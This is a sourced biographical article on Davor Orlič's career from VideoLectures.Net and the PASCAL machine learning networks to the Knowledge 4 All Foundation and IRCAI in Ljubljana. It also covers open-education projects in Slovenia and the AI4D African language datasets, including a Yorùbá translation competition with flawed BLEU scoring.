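# Davor Orlič: A Career from the PASCAL Machine Learning Network to the UNESCO-Backed AI Centre in Ljubljana

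## Orlič's education, posts and the institutions behind them

Davor Orlič is the chief operations officer of the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana, Slovenia, which works under the auspices of UNESCO. He is listed third on IRCAI's *Team* page, after the head and deputy head. He previously held the same post at the Knowledge 4 All Foundation (K4A), a charity registered in England that has run projects in open education and in AI for development, and for a time he held both jobs. Before holding either post, he worked on VideoLectures.Net, an online archive of recorded academic talks.

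Orlič manages AI institutions and is not an AI theorist. At IRCAI, other people hold the research and strategy posts, and his own writing is about applying existing tools. One example is an eight-page conference paper, Orlic, Cestnik and Urbancic's *What can videolectures.net and translectures do for opening higher education* (2014). His career is of interest mainly for its connections to PASCAL, a network of machine learning research groups that the EU began to fund in 2003. VideoLectures.Net, K4A and IRCAI all have ties to the network, and several of its scientists went on to run the organisations that employed him.

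### Education and posts

Orlič has an MA in Digital Humanities, a field that applies computing to texts, archives and other humanities material, from University College London (UCL), according to OEB's *Davor Orlic*, a 2018 speaker biography for a Berlin conference on learning technology. His public biographies don't give the year of the degree or mention any earlier degree, so it is unclear whether he took it before he started at VideoLectures.Net or mid-career.

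His posts are easier to date, though only at single points in time. He gave an interview, Checkpoint eLearning's *Profiling the Content* (2010), before a talk at the same Berlin conference, then called Online Educa. Orlič's *VideoLectures, transLectures and OpeningupSlovenia as a testing ground* (2014) is a set of slides from a Paris talk. A later biography comes from a Brazilian workshop on survey methods. It is undated, but the concept note, Cetic.br's *11th NIC.br Workshop on Survey Methodology* (2021), dates the event to 19–21 October 2021.

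| Date | Post | Organisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Publication manager | VideoLectures.Net | Checkpoint eLearning |
| 2014 | Representative (no title on the slides) | K4A | Orlič |
| 2018 | Chief operations officer | K4A | OEB |
| October 2021 | Chief operations officer of both | K4A and IRCAI | Cetic.br |
| Current | Chief operations officer | IRCAI | IRCAI |

In 2021 Orlič was running operations at both K4A, a London charity, and IRCAI in Ljubljana, so he did not leave the first to join the second. The table's last row doesn't prove that he has since left K4A, because it comes from an IRCAI team page, which need not list jobs elsewhere. The European Commission's *Davor Orlič*, an undated speaker biography that gives only the IRCAI post, doesn't prove it either.

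The two employers were hard to tell apart well before 2021. On the 2014 slides, Orlič signed for K4A, a British charity, but gave an e-mail address at the Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI), the research institute in Ljubljana that now houses IRCAI. He wrote that K4A was the administrative home of VideoLectures.Net and that JSI's artificial intelligence laboratory ran it. His own position seems to have followed the same pattern.

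JSI is therefore the one institution present at every stage. Founded in 1949, it is Slovenia's largest public institute for research in science and technology. OE Global's *Open Education for a Multicultural World*, the partner page of a 2014 conference in Ljubljana, lists about 1,000 staff, including some 400 scientists with doctorates, in fields from reactor physics to molecular biology. JSI's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory mainly analyses text, web pages and other large bodies of data. Its Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies set up VideoLectures.Net and was Orlič's base in 2010. In that year's interview he described software that would recommend lectures to each viewer. He spoke of it as the Centre's technology and said the Centre had already tried it in several test cases.

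The 2018 biography also credits him with managing multinational projects worth more than €10 million in total. Such totals count whole budgets, which the project partners divide among themselves. For scale, transLectures, an EU project to transcribe and translate recorded lectures, cost €4.5 million according to Orlič, who listed K4A as one of its six main partners.

### PASCAL and PASCAL2

PASCAL stands for Pattern Analysis, Statistical Modelling and Computational Learning. Machine learning, the network's subject, is the part of AI in which a program improves by finding patterns in data. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, the aim was to create a "Distributed Institute", a single institute in name whose members stayed at their own universities across Europe. It was to bring together three groups that seldom worked with one another: statisticians and learning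 theorists, who study what can be learned from data; algorithm designers; and researchers working on applications such as computer vision, speech, touch and brain-computer interfaces. The last group was to carry the theory to its users. The stated goal was a computer that people could interact with naturally, through several senses at once.

The University of Southampton coordinated the network, with 56 other participants. Some descriptions give its size as 56 and others as 57, presumably because some, such as the University of Helsinki's *Other projects*, which gives 57, include the coordinator. Most participants were in the EU, but several were in Israel and one was in Canberra. Two had addresses in Ljubljana.

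Sources disagree on how many people took part. INRIA, the French computer science institute, put the number at about 120 researchers, while K4A's description of its own origins, in AI4Europe's *Knowledge 4 All Foundation*, gives about 1,000. The two figures probably count different groups. Helsinki alone named 24 researchers on its PASCAL page. It was one of thirteen core sites and so likely larger than most, but 120 people across 57 institutions would average only about two each. The figure of 120 fits a list of senior members at the start, and 1,000 is plausible if it includes students and everyone who joined over the following decade.

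The dates also vary a little. Helsinki and INRIA date the first network from December 2003 to November 2007, a four-year term. LRI's *PASCAL*, from a computer science laboratory near Paris, gives an end date of February 2008, which looks like a short extension to close the gap before the next grant. PASCAL2 then ran from 1 March 2008 to 28 February 2013, according to *PASCAL2*, the project page of Idiap, a Swiss partner institute. The two networks therefore lasted a little over nine years, about a year less than K4A's "approximately 10 years" ending in 2014.

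PASCAL2 kept Southampton as coordinator but had a smaller group of 30 other participants, including JSI and UCL. Researchers at institutions outside the contract could still join the network's activities under what CORDIS calls an open membership policy. The network's focus also shifted from interfaces towards robots and what the EU then called artificial cognitive systems, meaning machines that perceive, learn and act.

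CORDIS lists both grants as Networks of Excellence, an EU instrument that paid mostly for existing research groups to cooperate, for example by meeting or working on a shared data set, whereas an ordinary research grant pays to hire people to solve a problem. Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, recorded €19,071 from PASCAL for 2004 to 2008, too little to staff a laboratory. Its share of KerMIT, a conventional EU research project on images and text, had been €518,099 over about three years, roughly 27 times as much. One college's figures can't represent all 57 institutions, and the core sites presumably received more.

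Workshops were one typical use of the network's funding. Under a call for proposals that TU Darmstadt published for one PASCAL2 programme, applicants had to submit a page on the topic, the organisers' names, a venue, a draft schedule and an itemised list of what they wanted the network to pay for, and declare their other sources of money. The programme's organisers preferred meetings built around open discussion and warned against "mini-conferences".

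The network had several other programmes, most of them also small. "Pump-priming" gave groups initial funding to start a piece of work. The Harvest programme had academic and industrial researchers work closely together, and an Industrial Club was meant to get new methods into use faster. The Challenges programme, which the French computer scientist Michèle Sebag managed in the first network, ran competitions in which organisers set a task and supplied shared data, and teams from different laboratories tried their methods on it. This is useful in machine learning because teams can directly compare results on the same data, which they usually cannot do when each laboratory uses its own.

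PASCAL spent its money on meetings, which produced many talks, and JSI's team recorded them for VideoLectures.Net. In February 2008 the network held a symposium at Bled, Slovenia, to look back on the first PASCAL and launch the second. The archive's page for it, *Pascal Symposium meeting, Bled 2008* (2008), lists technical lectures on learning from partial feedback and on brain-computer interfaces. It also lists a report on a machine learning "bootcamp" from the year before, a talk on web demonstrations for the general public, and a 25-minute presentation of a "PASCAL virtual learning space". The audience was small and specialised, and most of the talks have had roughly 3,000 to 5,000 views since then. But the lectures remained available after the grants ended. OE Global described PASCAL2 as the main supporter of VideoLectures.Net and the charity K4A as the successor to PASCAL2, so K4A had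 an archive to look after when the network closed.

### The colleagues

Four scientists appear at nearly every stage of Orlič's career. John Shawe-Taylor, a British researcher in statistical learning theory who moved from Southampton to UCL, coordinated the first PASCAL network. He now chairs K4A and heads IRCAI, and Orlič has served under him as chief operations officer at both. Mitja Jermol, who gave the Bled talk on the virtual learning space, is deputy head of IRCAI. Marko Grobelnik, who presented the Harvest programme at Bled with Nicola Cancedda, works on research and strategy at IRCAI, as does Dunja Mladenić. The team page lists JSI e-mail addresses for all four.

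All four also sit on K4A's board. The Charity Commission's register page, *Knowledge 4 All Foundation Limited*, lists six trustees in seven entries because Shawe-Taylor appears twice, as chair from 9 September 2009 and as an ordinary trustee from 8 February 2012. Jermol, Grobelnik, Mladenić and Colin de la Higuera also joined on 8 February 2012. De la Higuera had been on a recorded panel with Shawe-Taylor and Grobelnik at Bled. The sixth trustee, Rayid Ghani, joined in February 2014. Neither de la Higuera nor Ghani is on IRCAI's team page.

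Orlič is not a trustee of K4A. Under English charity law, trustees control a charity and are responsible for it, so he worked for the board and had no vote on it. This affects how much of the institutions' history one should attribute to him. "Managing" the foundation, as used in a biography of him, refers to running daily operations under a board on which his JSI colleagues held four of the six places.

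The overlap also helps to explain how he could hold two posts at once. The chair of one body was the head of the other, and largely the same people decided on strategy at both. It is fair to ask whether it is healthy for a charity and a UNESCO-backed centre to share so much of their leadership. The register lists the trustees but does not show how the two bodies divided work, staff or money.

### The sources on Orlič

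There is no full-length biography or journalistic profile of Orlič. Most public information about him comes from short speaker biographies published by conferences and institutions, and he or his employers probably supplied most of these. In 2018 OEB described him as working "at the intersection of research, technologies, policies and business innovation" in education. The European Commission uses the same phrase, with "AI" in place of "education" at the end. The two organisations are unlikely to have written this phrase independently. Both texts also call him by his first name, which conference offices don't usually do when writing about a stranger.

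These sources are still good enough for the table of posts, since a person can be expected to get his own job title right, and someone would soon correct an employer's page or a conference programme if he did not. They are much weaker on credit. According to the 2018 text, he "created" OpeningupSlovenia, a national programme to try out open education, but his own slides from four years earlier list eleven bodies behind it, including four universities and the education ministry.

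The second kind of source is Orlič's own words, in the 2010 interview, the 2014 slides and his later statements on AI. They are first-hand evidence of what he wanted to do and how he presented it, but are less useful for judging whether it worked.

Registers and project records carry more weight because false entries have consequences, but even these are not wholly independent. Trustees update their own entries in the charity register, and the project descriptions in CORDIS are largely in the applicants' own words. The PASCAL entry, for example, includes the phrase "We therefore propose". The project records are reliable on who took part and under what kind of grant, but they mostly describe what a project's members promised to do, not what it achieved.

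A search for him should include several spellings of his surname. The Slovenian form is Orlič, but IRCAI's team page uses Orlić, OEB and the bibliographic databases use Orlic, and the 2010 interview begins with "Orliè".

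## Recorded lectures and open education in Slovenia

### VideoLectures.Net

VideoLectures.Net dates from 2001 and grew out of recordings of JSI's seminars. The team later filmed conferences and summer schools, many of them part of EU research projects in computer science. Orlič reported in a Slovenian-language editorial, *videolectures.net* (2008), that outside institutions such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were also contributing videos. He named Noam Chomsky and Umberto Eco among the speakers and put the traffic at up to 3,000 visitors a day.

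Two later counts show how the archive grew. The first, in rounded figures, is from Orlič's 2014 slides. The second is from *Odpiranje slovenskega visokošolskega izobraževanja* (Florjančič, 2022), a study of how open Slovenian higher education has become.

| | 2008 | 2014 | February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 4,819 | 16,000 | 22,707 |
| All recordings | 5,950 | 18,000 | 26,297 |
| Authors | 3,823 | 12,000 | no count |
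| Events | 245 | 900 | no count |
| Source | Orlič's editorial | Orlič's slides | Florjančič |

The archive added about 11,000 lectures between the first two counts and fewer than 7,000 between the last two, over roughly the same length of time. Growth may have slowed because PASCAL2, the archive's main supporter, ended in 2013. The archive stayed close to its origins, with more than half of its recordings in computer science in 2020. Its audience in 2014 was worldwide, with the United States, India and Slovenia at the top of Orlič's list of countries. But his total of 6 million video views averages only about 375 per lecture.

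The archive won a World Summit Award for science and technology content in 2009. In 2013 a jury for the same competition chose it as one of the eight best of 200 past winners. On his slides, Orlič credited the honour to the United Nations in one place and to UNESCO in another. ICNM, an Austrian non-profit, runs the awards within the framework of a UN summit on the information society, so the phrase "UNESCO award winner" on one slide probably overstates UNESCO's role.

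IRCAI's team now runs the archive and offers conference organisers filming, slide synchronisation and permanent hosting. Lectures are free to watch, but the default licence forbids commercial use and adapted versions. A teacher may therefore show a lecture but needs permission to publish an edited or translated version. Orlič called the archive the largest collection of open educational resources (OER), but stricter definitions of OER require a right to adapt, so lectures under that licence would not qualify.

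Orlič's biographies suggest that he co-founded the archive, but the evidence supports little more than calling him an early team member. OEB and *Policy Approaches to Open Education in Europe*, a 2017 report from the EU's Joint Research Centre for which he was interviewed, both describe him as a co-founder. The description probably came from him both times. Wikipedia names Sebastjan Mislej as the founder, under the patronage of Marko Grobelnik, and lists Orlič in the first team. Orlič's 2008 editorial fits that version better, since he wrote of "our group" without calling himself a founder. Two years later, his title was publication manager. A project that grows out of seminar recordings has no clear founding day, and people who join early often call themselves co-founders in good faith.

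### The 2010 interview on personalised learning

By 2010 Orlič's main concern was how people would find the right lecture. Two years earlier he had written in the editorial that the archive should work as an intelligent filter, guided partly by users' choices. It would keep talks of general interest at the top and direct specialised ones to the groups that could use them.

In the interview with Checkpoint eLearning, he went further and said he wanted to fit the selection of videos to each person. He defined full personalisation as covering the content, the teaching methods, the guidance, the learner's motivation and the learning goal. He planned to personalise only the content, through the choice of videos, because people used VideoLectures.Net to study by themselves and the teaching methods were already fixed.

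He described three tools. The first enriched text, which usually means labelling the people, topics and concepts in it so that a program can identify its subject. The second mined data on users to target them, and the third recommended content according to their preferences. He did not explain how the tools would exchange information, but their names suggest that the first would identify what each lecture covers, the second would infer what each viewer knows and wants, and the third would match the two. The system could then offer a viewer who had finished two introductory statistics lectures a harder one instead of the archive's most popular talk. According to Orlič, people had so far used these technologies separately, for specific purposes, and the new step was to merge them into one suite.

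His slogan for this was that learners should get "all you need to stay slim" instead of "all you can eat". He also expected institutions to benefit by learning who their online students were and how they behaved. He did not discuss whether students would agree to this profiling. His ambitions had grown by 2014, when his slides listed recording students' reading and viewing habits, predicting their performance and helping to grade some of their assignments.

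He gave no results in the interview, so it is evidence only of a plan. Ten years later the archive was still hard to use. Florjančič found it poorly organised and technologically outdated despite its search function, and it still depended on Adobe's Flash Player. A recommender may have been running on the site, but it had not solved the problem he had described in the interview.

### transLectures and its successors

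Recorded lectures offer little text for enrichment beyond a title, a summary and perhaps the slides. The €4.5 million transLectures project, which ran from November 2011 to October 2014, aimed to transcribe lectures and translate the transcripts. It covered six translation directions: English to and from Spanish, English to and from Slovenian, and English into French and German.

The Universitat Politècnica de València coordinated transLectures. The other partners were JSI, RWTH Aachen University, Xerox's French company, the European Media Laboratory in Germany and the subtitling firm Deluxe. Orlič counted K4A as a main partner and left out JSI, whereas MLLP's *transLectures*, the results page of the Valencia research group that led the project, lists JSI as a partner and K4A as a "third party". In EU grants, that term generally means a body that contributes to the work without signing the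 grant agreement.

The process starts with speech recognition. A general-purpose recogniser does badly on lectures because speakers use technical words that rarely appear in its training data. The project therefore adapted its recognisers to the lectures using the speakers' slides and related documents from the web. According to MLLP, the slides were remarkably effective.

Machine translation then turns the transcript into another language. If the recogniser gets a word wrong, the translation will be wrong too, so a person normally corrects the transcript first and the translation afterwards.

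According to CORDIS, the project planned for human correction from the start because its members thought fully automatic methods were unlikely to be accurate enough. The speech recogniser gives each word a confidence score, and a person checks only the words with low scores. Checking 5–10% of the words cut errors by 20–30%, so a transcript with 20 errors per 100 words would end up with 14 to 16. The same approach brought only modest gains in translation.

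The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, which is the number of words that someone must insert, delete or replace to correct it, divided by the number of words in the corrected version. *Multilingual Videos for MOOCs and OER* (Valor Miró, Baquero-Arnal and colleagues, 2018) reports rates of 18.4% for Spanish and 21.9% for English when the Valencia group's systems were tested on the university's own teaching videos. The paper puts commercial human transcription at about 10% and uses 25% as the limit for a useful automatic transcript. It measures translations by translation edit rate, which also counts moving words as a change. That rate was 33.2% from Spanish into English, and 27.0% from English into Spanish on a set of online courses. Correcting a translation is quicker than starting again when the rate is below 50%.

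Those rates are good for their time but may understate the errors to expect on VideoLectures.Net. The developers measured the rates themselves, mostly on short videos of one person talking to a camera, and the English figure is based on 25 of them. On nine other English videos, all by one speaker with a difficult accent, the error rate rose to 39.2%. YouTube's captions had an error rate of 65.9% on the same videos, so adaptation clearly helped, but an archive of international conferences includes many speakers with difficult accents. Valor Miró and colleagues also did not test Slovenian, the language that mattered most in Ljubljana. Recognition of Slovenian has improved greatly since. MEZZANINE, a Slovenian speech technology project, reached a word error rate of 4.02% on a standard test with a model trained on 15,000 hours of speech.

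A lecturer needs about ten hours to transcribe one hour of video by hand and about thirty to translate it. Starting from an automatic draft, even an imperfect one, saved between 25% and 75% of that time. If the 16,000 lectures of 2014 averaged only half an hour each, one person would have needed more than forty years of full-time work to transcribe them by hand.

Orlič's role was to advocate for the technology, which specialists elsewhere had largely built. On his slides he argued that many non-native speakers understand a talk better by reading than by listening, and that no language reaches more than 20% of the world's population. He asked his audience to imagine the whole archive in most of the world's languages. By his count, about 1,300 languages have more than 100,000 native speakers, and transLectures handled five. His 2014 paper with Cestnik and Urbančič takes up the same theme, and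 its full title refers to opening higher education "to the multicultural world".

He stayed with the subject in TraMOOC, a project on machine translation for massive open online courses. His publication list on csauthors.net includes the project's papers from 2015 and 2016. OEB also credits him with launching Translexy, "the first large-scale automatic translation service for education". The word "first" is doubtful, because EMMA, an EU project that ran from 2014 to 2016, had already built automatic transcription and translation into a platform with more than 30 online courses.

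X5GON, another EU project, combined the work on language with the personalisation Orlič had talked about in 2010. It was meant to connect separate OER sites into one network and recommend material across all of them, whatever its language, subject or format. *Policy Approaches to Open Education in Europe* describes the software mostly in the future tense, so it provides no evidence of how well the recommendations worked. Orlič remained interested in the underlying problem and in 2020 co-authored a workshop report on user modelling, the technique of inferring what a person knows and wants.

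### OpeningupSlovenia

Orlič's Paris slides also set out a much larger plan to make a whole country the test site for open education. He dated the title slide 23 July 2014, but apparently meant June, because the footers read 25 June and *deux MOOC SILLAGES pour l’accès aux grandes écoles* (Van de Wiele, Roche and Nguyen, 2014) dated what appears to be the same meeting to 23 and 24 June. The OpeningupSlovenia initiative was then two months old, and its first call for proposals, worth €1.4 million, had just opened.

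He began by arguing that effort was being wasted. One slide named well over a hundred European projects, many of them on learning technology, and he then listed what had kept such work from having a larger combined effect. He said that the results were fragmentary, that different subjects and levels of education worked separately, and that the law had little connection with what teachers and learners needed. He also listed barriers to putting results into practice, a narrow idea of openness, and problems with the quality of content and services. The obstacle most important to his case was the lack of a large test bed for trying things out on a whole education system at once. He thought ordinary reform was too slow for this because it typically took five to ten years.

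In his view, Slovenia could be that test bed because it was small enough for policies to work and large enough to provide meaningful data. It also had the technology, the content and interested institutions. The open system would first grow in parallel to formal education, then be connected to it and finally be integrated with it. The programme would expand at the same pace, from Slovenia to South East Europe and then to all of Europe.

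This argument has a weakness. A small country where people in the ministry, the universities and the main research institute know one another well is a good place to start an experiment, but for the same reason success there is weak evidence that the approach would work in Germany or France. Orlič and a colleague, Urbančič, were more careful in their chapter in *Opening up Education*, granting that some situations call for protection and control, that people disagree about the right level of openness, and that proposed solutions need testing.

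The launch on 23 April 2014, at an open education conference in Ljubljana, had strong political support, but Slovenia had not formally adopted a strategy. *Policy Approaches to Open Education in Europe* describes a voluntary framework with no founding document of its own, and the Slovenian government later listed it in its guidelines on computers in education as a "bottom up initiative". In the European Commission press release *Opening up Education* (2014), the EU's education commissioner was nonetheless delighted that Slovenia had "adopted a national strategy".

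The same 2017 report gives the fullest account of the results, though its three interviewees were Orlič, Jermol and someone who worked at the ministry. In MyMachine, which JSI funded, pupils and students from 27 schools and universities had worked together to design and build a child's "dream machine", producing 18 prototypes. Six much larger projects on new ways of learning had €12.58 million for 2017 to 2022, far more than the first call had offered. The money came partly from the European Social Fund, and the projects involved at least 285 schools. But OpeningupSlovenia was an umbrella for projects with their own funding, and some might well have gone ahead without it.

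The universities moved much more slowly. In January 2018 Florjančič interviewed vice-deans and quality officers at the University of Primorska, one of the eleven bodies behind the initiative. They said that teachers were overworked, that nobody paid for open materials, that research counted for more than teaching and that copyright was unsettled. Some thought their teaching was already open because the public could attend lectures, although most timetables were not public. Students were not pressing for change, since most already studied free of charge. These were two group interviews at one university, so staff elsewhere may have been keener. The University of Nova Gorica, for example, created a master's programme in planning and leading open education and first advertised places for 2020/21.

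However, a degree about open education still falls short of an open system connected to the formal one. In 2022, eight years after the launch, Florjančič was still recommending that Slovenian universities offer online courses that students anywhere in the country could count towards their degrees. This proposal was roughly Orlič's second step.

Orlič was the initiative's project officer according to the 2017 report, and its lead according to oerpolicy.eu, a website on OER policy. Both titles are better supported than the claim in his biography that he created the initiative.

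### The UNESCO chair, the 2017 congress and the 2019 Recommendation

The success of VideoLectures.Net helped the Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI) obtain a UNESCO chair on open technologies for open educational resources and open learning, according to Université Côte d'Azur's *Chaire UNESCO IJS*. A UNESCO chair is a research and teaching programme that an institution runs under an agreement with UNESCO, with a named academic in charge. JSI's *New UNESCO Chair on Open Technologies for Open Educational Resources* names Mitja Jermol as the holder, and he still held the chair in February 2025, when Ricciardi (2025) interviewed him in *Mitja Jermol*. The chair's main activities include Open Education for a Better World, an online mentoring programme for people developing open teaching materials on social problems.

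OEB says that Orlič "established" the chair. He was certainly promoting it early, since his 2014 slides list a UNESCO chair on open software for OER among the planned activities, and he may have done much of the preparatory work. But the agreement was JSI's and the post was Jermol's, so "helped to establish" would be fairer.

His biography also describes him as curator of the second World OER Congress, which UNESCO held in Ljubljana in September 2017, and says the congress brought together 500 policymakers. Kongres Magazine, an events industry trade magazine, names Gašper Hrastelj of the Slovenian National Commission for UNESCO as head coordinator. Both could be true if Orlič chose speakers and topics while Hrastelj ran the organisation. The evidence for Hrastelj's role is somewhat better because an outside publication gave him the title, although it did so in the introduction to a friendly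 interview.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on OER in 2019. It is not legally binding, but it gives governments an agreed text to work from. Kongres Magazine again identifies Hrastelj as the Slovenian connected with the process. Orlič's 2018 biography predates the Recommendation, and any credit he can reasonably have for it is indirect, through whatever he did for the congress two years earlier.

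## The Knowledge 4 All Foundation and its African language programme

### Founding and the link to PASCAL

K4A became a company on 9 September 2009, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for Knowledge 4 All Foundation*. PASCAL2 still had more than three years to run at that point. K4A gained charitable status on 9 March 2012. The Charity Commission removed it from the register in September 2013, saying it did not operate, then re-registered it a week later. The short gap suggests a clerical problem.

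The foundation's stated object is to advance education by promoting equal access to scientific and academic knowledge, especially through electronic media and for developing countries. This doesn't mention machine learning, but it suits a lecture archive and is broad enough to cover the later work in Africa.

K4A continued PASCAL's work through the same people, archive and way of working, but it was not PASCAL's legal successor, because PASCAL2 was funded by a grant to a group of institutions and ended when the grant did. Shawe-Taylor was K4A's first director. Companies House's *People for Knowledge 4 All Foundation* dates the appointments of Grobelnik, Jermol, Mladenić and de la Higuera to March 2010, two years before they appear as trustees in the charity register. Steve Gunn of Southampton, PASCAL's coordinating university, joined the same month and left in 2014.

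In 2021 the Hewlett Foundation, an American grant-maker, still used PASCAL's vocabulary for K4A, calling it a "distributed institute" and describing its research in the words of PASCAL's full name. On AI4Europe, K4A says it has co-funded more than 260 events and over 60 machine learning challenges. Most of these probably date from the PASCAL years, since K4A had only two employees in each year from 2020 to 2024.

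### Whether Orlič co-founded K4A

It is unclear who first called Orlič a co-founder of K4A. His 2018 OEB biography calls him a co-founder of VideoLectures.Net but not of K4A. The two organisations were so close that someone may have carried the title over.

Companies House lists nine officers since 2009: six current directors, one former director and two former secretaries. Orlič is not among them, but the list covers only people who held a legal office in the company. Someone can propose a charity, write its first plans and run it for years without being a director or secretary, and a chief operations officer is often just a senior employee.

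The dates are stronger evidence against the claim than the register is. Orlič was still publication manager of VideoLectures.Net over a year after K4A became a company, and the earliest dated evidence of him at K4A is from 2014. He may have helped to set it up from Ljubljana, but the evidence only supports calling him its long-serving manager.

### Income and the decision to close

K4A depended on project grants, and its income rose and fell with them. The figures below come from its annual accounts, except for the last row, which comes from the Charity Commission.

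| Year to 31 March | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £387,988 | £364,778 |
| 2021 | £202,544 | £271,917 |
| 2022 | £475,852 | £286,051 |
| 2023 | £211,166 | £456,404 |
| 2024 | £40,035 | £74,750 |
| 2025 | £12,709 | £31,012 |

In the Knowledge 4 All Foundation's *Annual report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2021), the trustees attributed the first fall mostly to a lack of income from charitable activities, which had brought in £138,226 of event sponsorship the year before.

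They gave no reason for the fall in income after 2022, but the Knowledge 4 All Foundation's *Annual report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2023) shows that income for Masakhane, an online community of researchers working on African languages, fell from £257,976 in the peak year to £15,222 the next. The £257,976 was more than half of the foundation's income that year.

In the same accounts, approved in June 2024, the trustees said they were working towards closing the charity. Santander had closed the charity's bank account at very short notice, and the trustees had failed to open a new one and were relying on a temporary arrangement. They repeated the decision in the Knowledge 4 All Foundation's *Annual report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), approved that December, and thought closure likely within a year. They attributed the closure to the banking problem, not the loss of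 income. K4A still existed when its figures for the year to March 2025 were due, and it reported them on time.

### The AI4D outreach project

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which leads the AI4D programme, provided £179,491 of K4A's income in the year to March 2020, nearly half the total. *Outreach Programme to Strengthen the AI4D Network*, a final report by Orlic, Shawe-Taylor and Siminyu (2021), gives the fullest account of K4A's work for IDRC. The project was meant to strengthen a "Network of Excellence" in AI in sub-Saharan Africa, a label PASCAL had also carried. The plan was also much like PASCAL, with a launch conference and a fund for travel to events.

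The pandemic stopped both. K4A spent part of the travel money on online registrations for a language workshop at ICLR 2020, a large machine learning conference, and moved part of the conference money into small research projects. Orlič and colleagues wrote that the project had achieved all its milestones, but in the table below they marked these two as not reached. The new use of the money was sensible, but IDRC had agreed to fund a different project.

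K4A ran the small grants with IndabaX, the national offshoots of the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning gathering. Applicants had to work in Africa, use machine learning or data science, consider the Sustainable Development Goals and deliver something by the end of January 2021. Reviewers chose 11 of 109 applications, and each project received between $4,000 and $8,000, so the grants totalled at most $88,000. IDRC and the Swedish aid agency Sida funded the scheme with K4A and IRCAI.

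Some teams produced a good deal for that money. One in Tanzania published a dataset for diagnosing poultry diseases, and one in Senegal collected spoken commands in local languages and released the data, the code and a working application. Others had less to show. The only evidence in the report for the projects on health misinformation in Nigeria and coral reefs off Mozambique is a web page and a set of slides.

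### Building the language datasets

Most of the project concerned language. *AI4D* (2020), a paper on the programme's first data competition, puts the number of African languages at more than 2,000. Many of them are spoken but not written. Translation systems learn from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), and for many African languages the main source was JW300, a collection taken from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. Models trained on it picked up its religious vocabulary. Orlič and colleagues give the example of "Canada" being translated as "Canaan".

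*AI4D* (Siminyu, Kalipe and colleagues, 2021), which Orlič co-wrote, describes the three phases of the work. The first was an open contest for new datasets. Its two rounds drew 52 submissions across 15 languages, and 13 won prizes. The organisers learned that monthly judging was a mistake, because teams submitted several small datasets when one large one would have been more useful. Anyone could enter, but the good entries came from people who already knew language research. Teams that mixed computer scientists with translators and linguists captured the languages best.

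The second phase was a fellowship designed around those lessons. Nine teams from the contest received three to four months of research funding, regular calls with one another, and legal advice on copyright and data protection. Orlič and colleagues counted 29 researchers, nine languages, 22 countries and 300 million speakers. The language count excludes a further dataset covering the official languages of South Africa. The 300 million figure must include everyone who speaks the languages, since few of them can have used the data.

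The datasets varied in kind as well as size:

| Language | Material | Planned or reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Ewe, Fongbe | Sentences paired with French | 50,000 each |
| Twi | Sentences translated from English | 50,000 |
| Wolof | Sentences read aloud by two voice actors | 40,000 |
| Tunisian Arabizi | Social media comments labelled by sentiment | 100,000 |
| Kiswahili | News items labelled by topic | 10,000 |
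| Chichewa | News items labelled by topic | 5,000 |

Siminyu and colleagues describe several difficulties. Many of the languages have no standard spelling, so the same word appeared in several forms, and the researchers turned to university language departments and bodies such as the Ewe Academy in Togo to make the texts uniform. Copyright holders were hard to find and often hard to persuade. Some voice actors dropped out partway, and the team had to start again because a speech dataset of this kind needs one voice throughout. Siminyu and colleagues attribute the dropouts largely to low pay. The rate for the Twi translations was 3 cents each, or $1,500 for all 50,000 if those were US cents.

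Orlič and his two co-authors also conceded in the final report that the datasets were too small to train models for real products. They expected the datasets to serve as benchmarks, fixed tests on which researchers can compare their methods. This was a modest but reasonable aim for a few months' work, since no such tests existed for most of these languages.

### The Yorùbá dataset and its competition

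Yorùbá has over 40 million native speakers, mostly in Nigeria and Benin. Adelani, Ruiter and colleagues (2021) built MENYO-20k, the dataset described in *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation*, from news, TED talks, proverbs from a Twitter account, a film transcript, radio broadcasts, part of a book and some software text. Professional translators translated the texts that existed in only one of the two languages, and then translators and native-speaking volunteers checked the results.

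Much of the checking concerned accents and dots, which many websites leave out. Without them, the Yorùbá words for "language", "crayfish", "trap" and "balcony" all become "ede". A translator into English can sometimes guess the right word from context, but a system that learns from unmarked text can't write correct Yorùbá.

The finished set had 20,100 sentence pairs, of which the team kept 10,070 for training systems and the rest for tuning and testing them. The third phase of the programme turned the datasets into competitions on Zindi, an African platform where data scientists compete on shared problems, much as teams had in PASCAL's Challenges programme. Zindi's *AI4D Yorùbá Machine Translation Challenge* (2020) offered $2,000 in prizes for translating Yorùbá into English and supplied about 10,000 sentence pairs for training. By the end of February 2021, according to Orlic and colleagues,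 314 people had enrolled, 33 were on the leaderboard and the best BLEU score was 0.43.

BLEU measures how far a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. It takes the share of the machine's single words that also occur in the human version (p₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄). The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BP is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 unless the machine's version is shorter than the human one, in which case it falls below 1. This keeps a system from scoring well by producing only the few words most likely to be correct.

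In an example a competitor posted on the Zindi forum, the human version was "A Disaster Relief Committee was formed to organize the long-term relief efforts." The machine's version had 18 words and began "A Disaster Relief Committee was set up to look after the needs". It shared 7 of its 18 single words with the human version, 4 of its 17 pairs, 3 of its 16 triples and 2 of its 15 runs of four. Multiplying the four shares and taking the fourth root gives 0.2187, the figure the competitor reported.

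By that standard 0.43 looks excellent. Researchers often multiply BLEU by 100, which would make it 43. On that scale, the best system that Adelani and colleagues built scored 18.2 from Yorùbá into English and Google's scored 22.4, so the competition's leading system would have been almost twice as good as Google's.

The scoring was broken. The same competitor pointed out, apparently in March 2021, that submitting the Yorùbá test sentences untranslated earned 0.4391. A standard BLEU calculation on the untranslated training sentences gave 0.0057. The 0.43 in the final report is therefore almost certainly worthless as a measure of translation. Orlič could hardly have known this in February, but Siminyu and colleagues still reported a best score of 0.468 in April.

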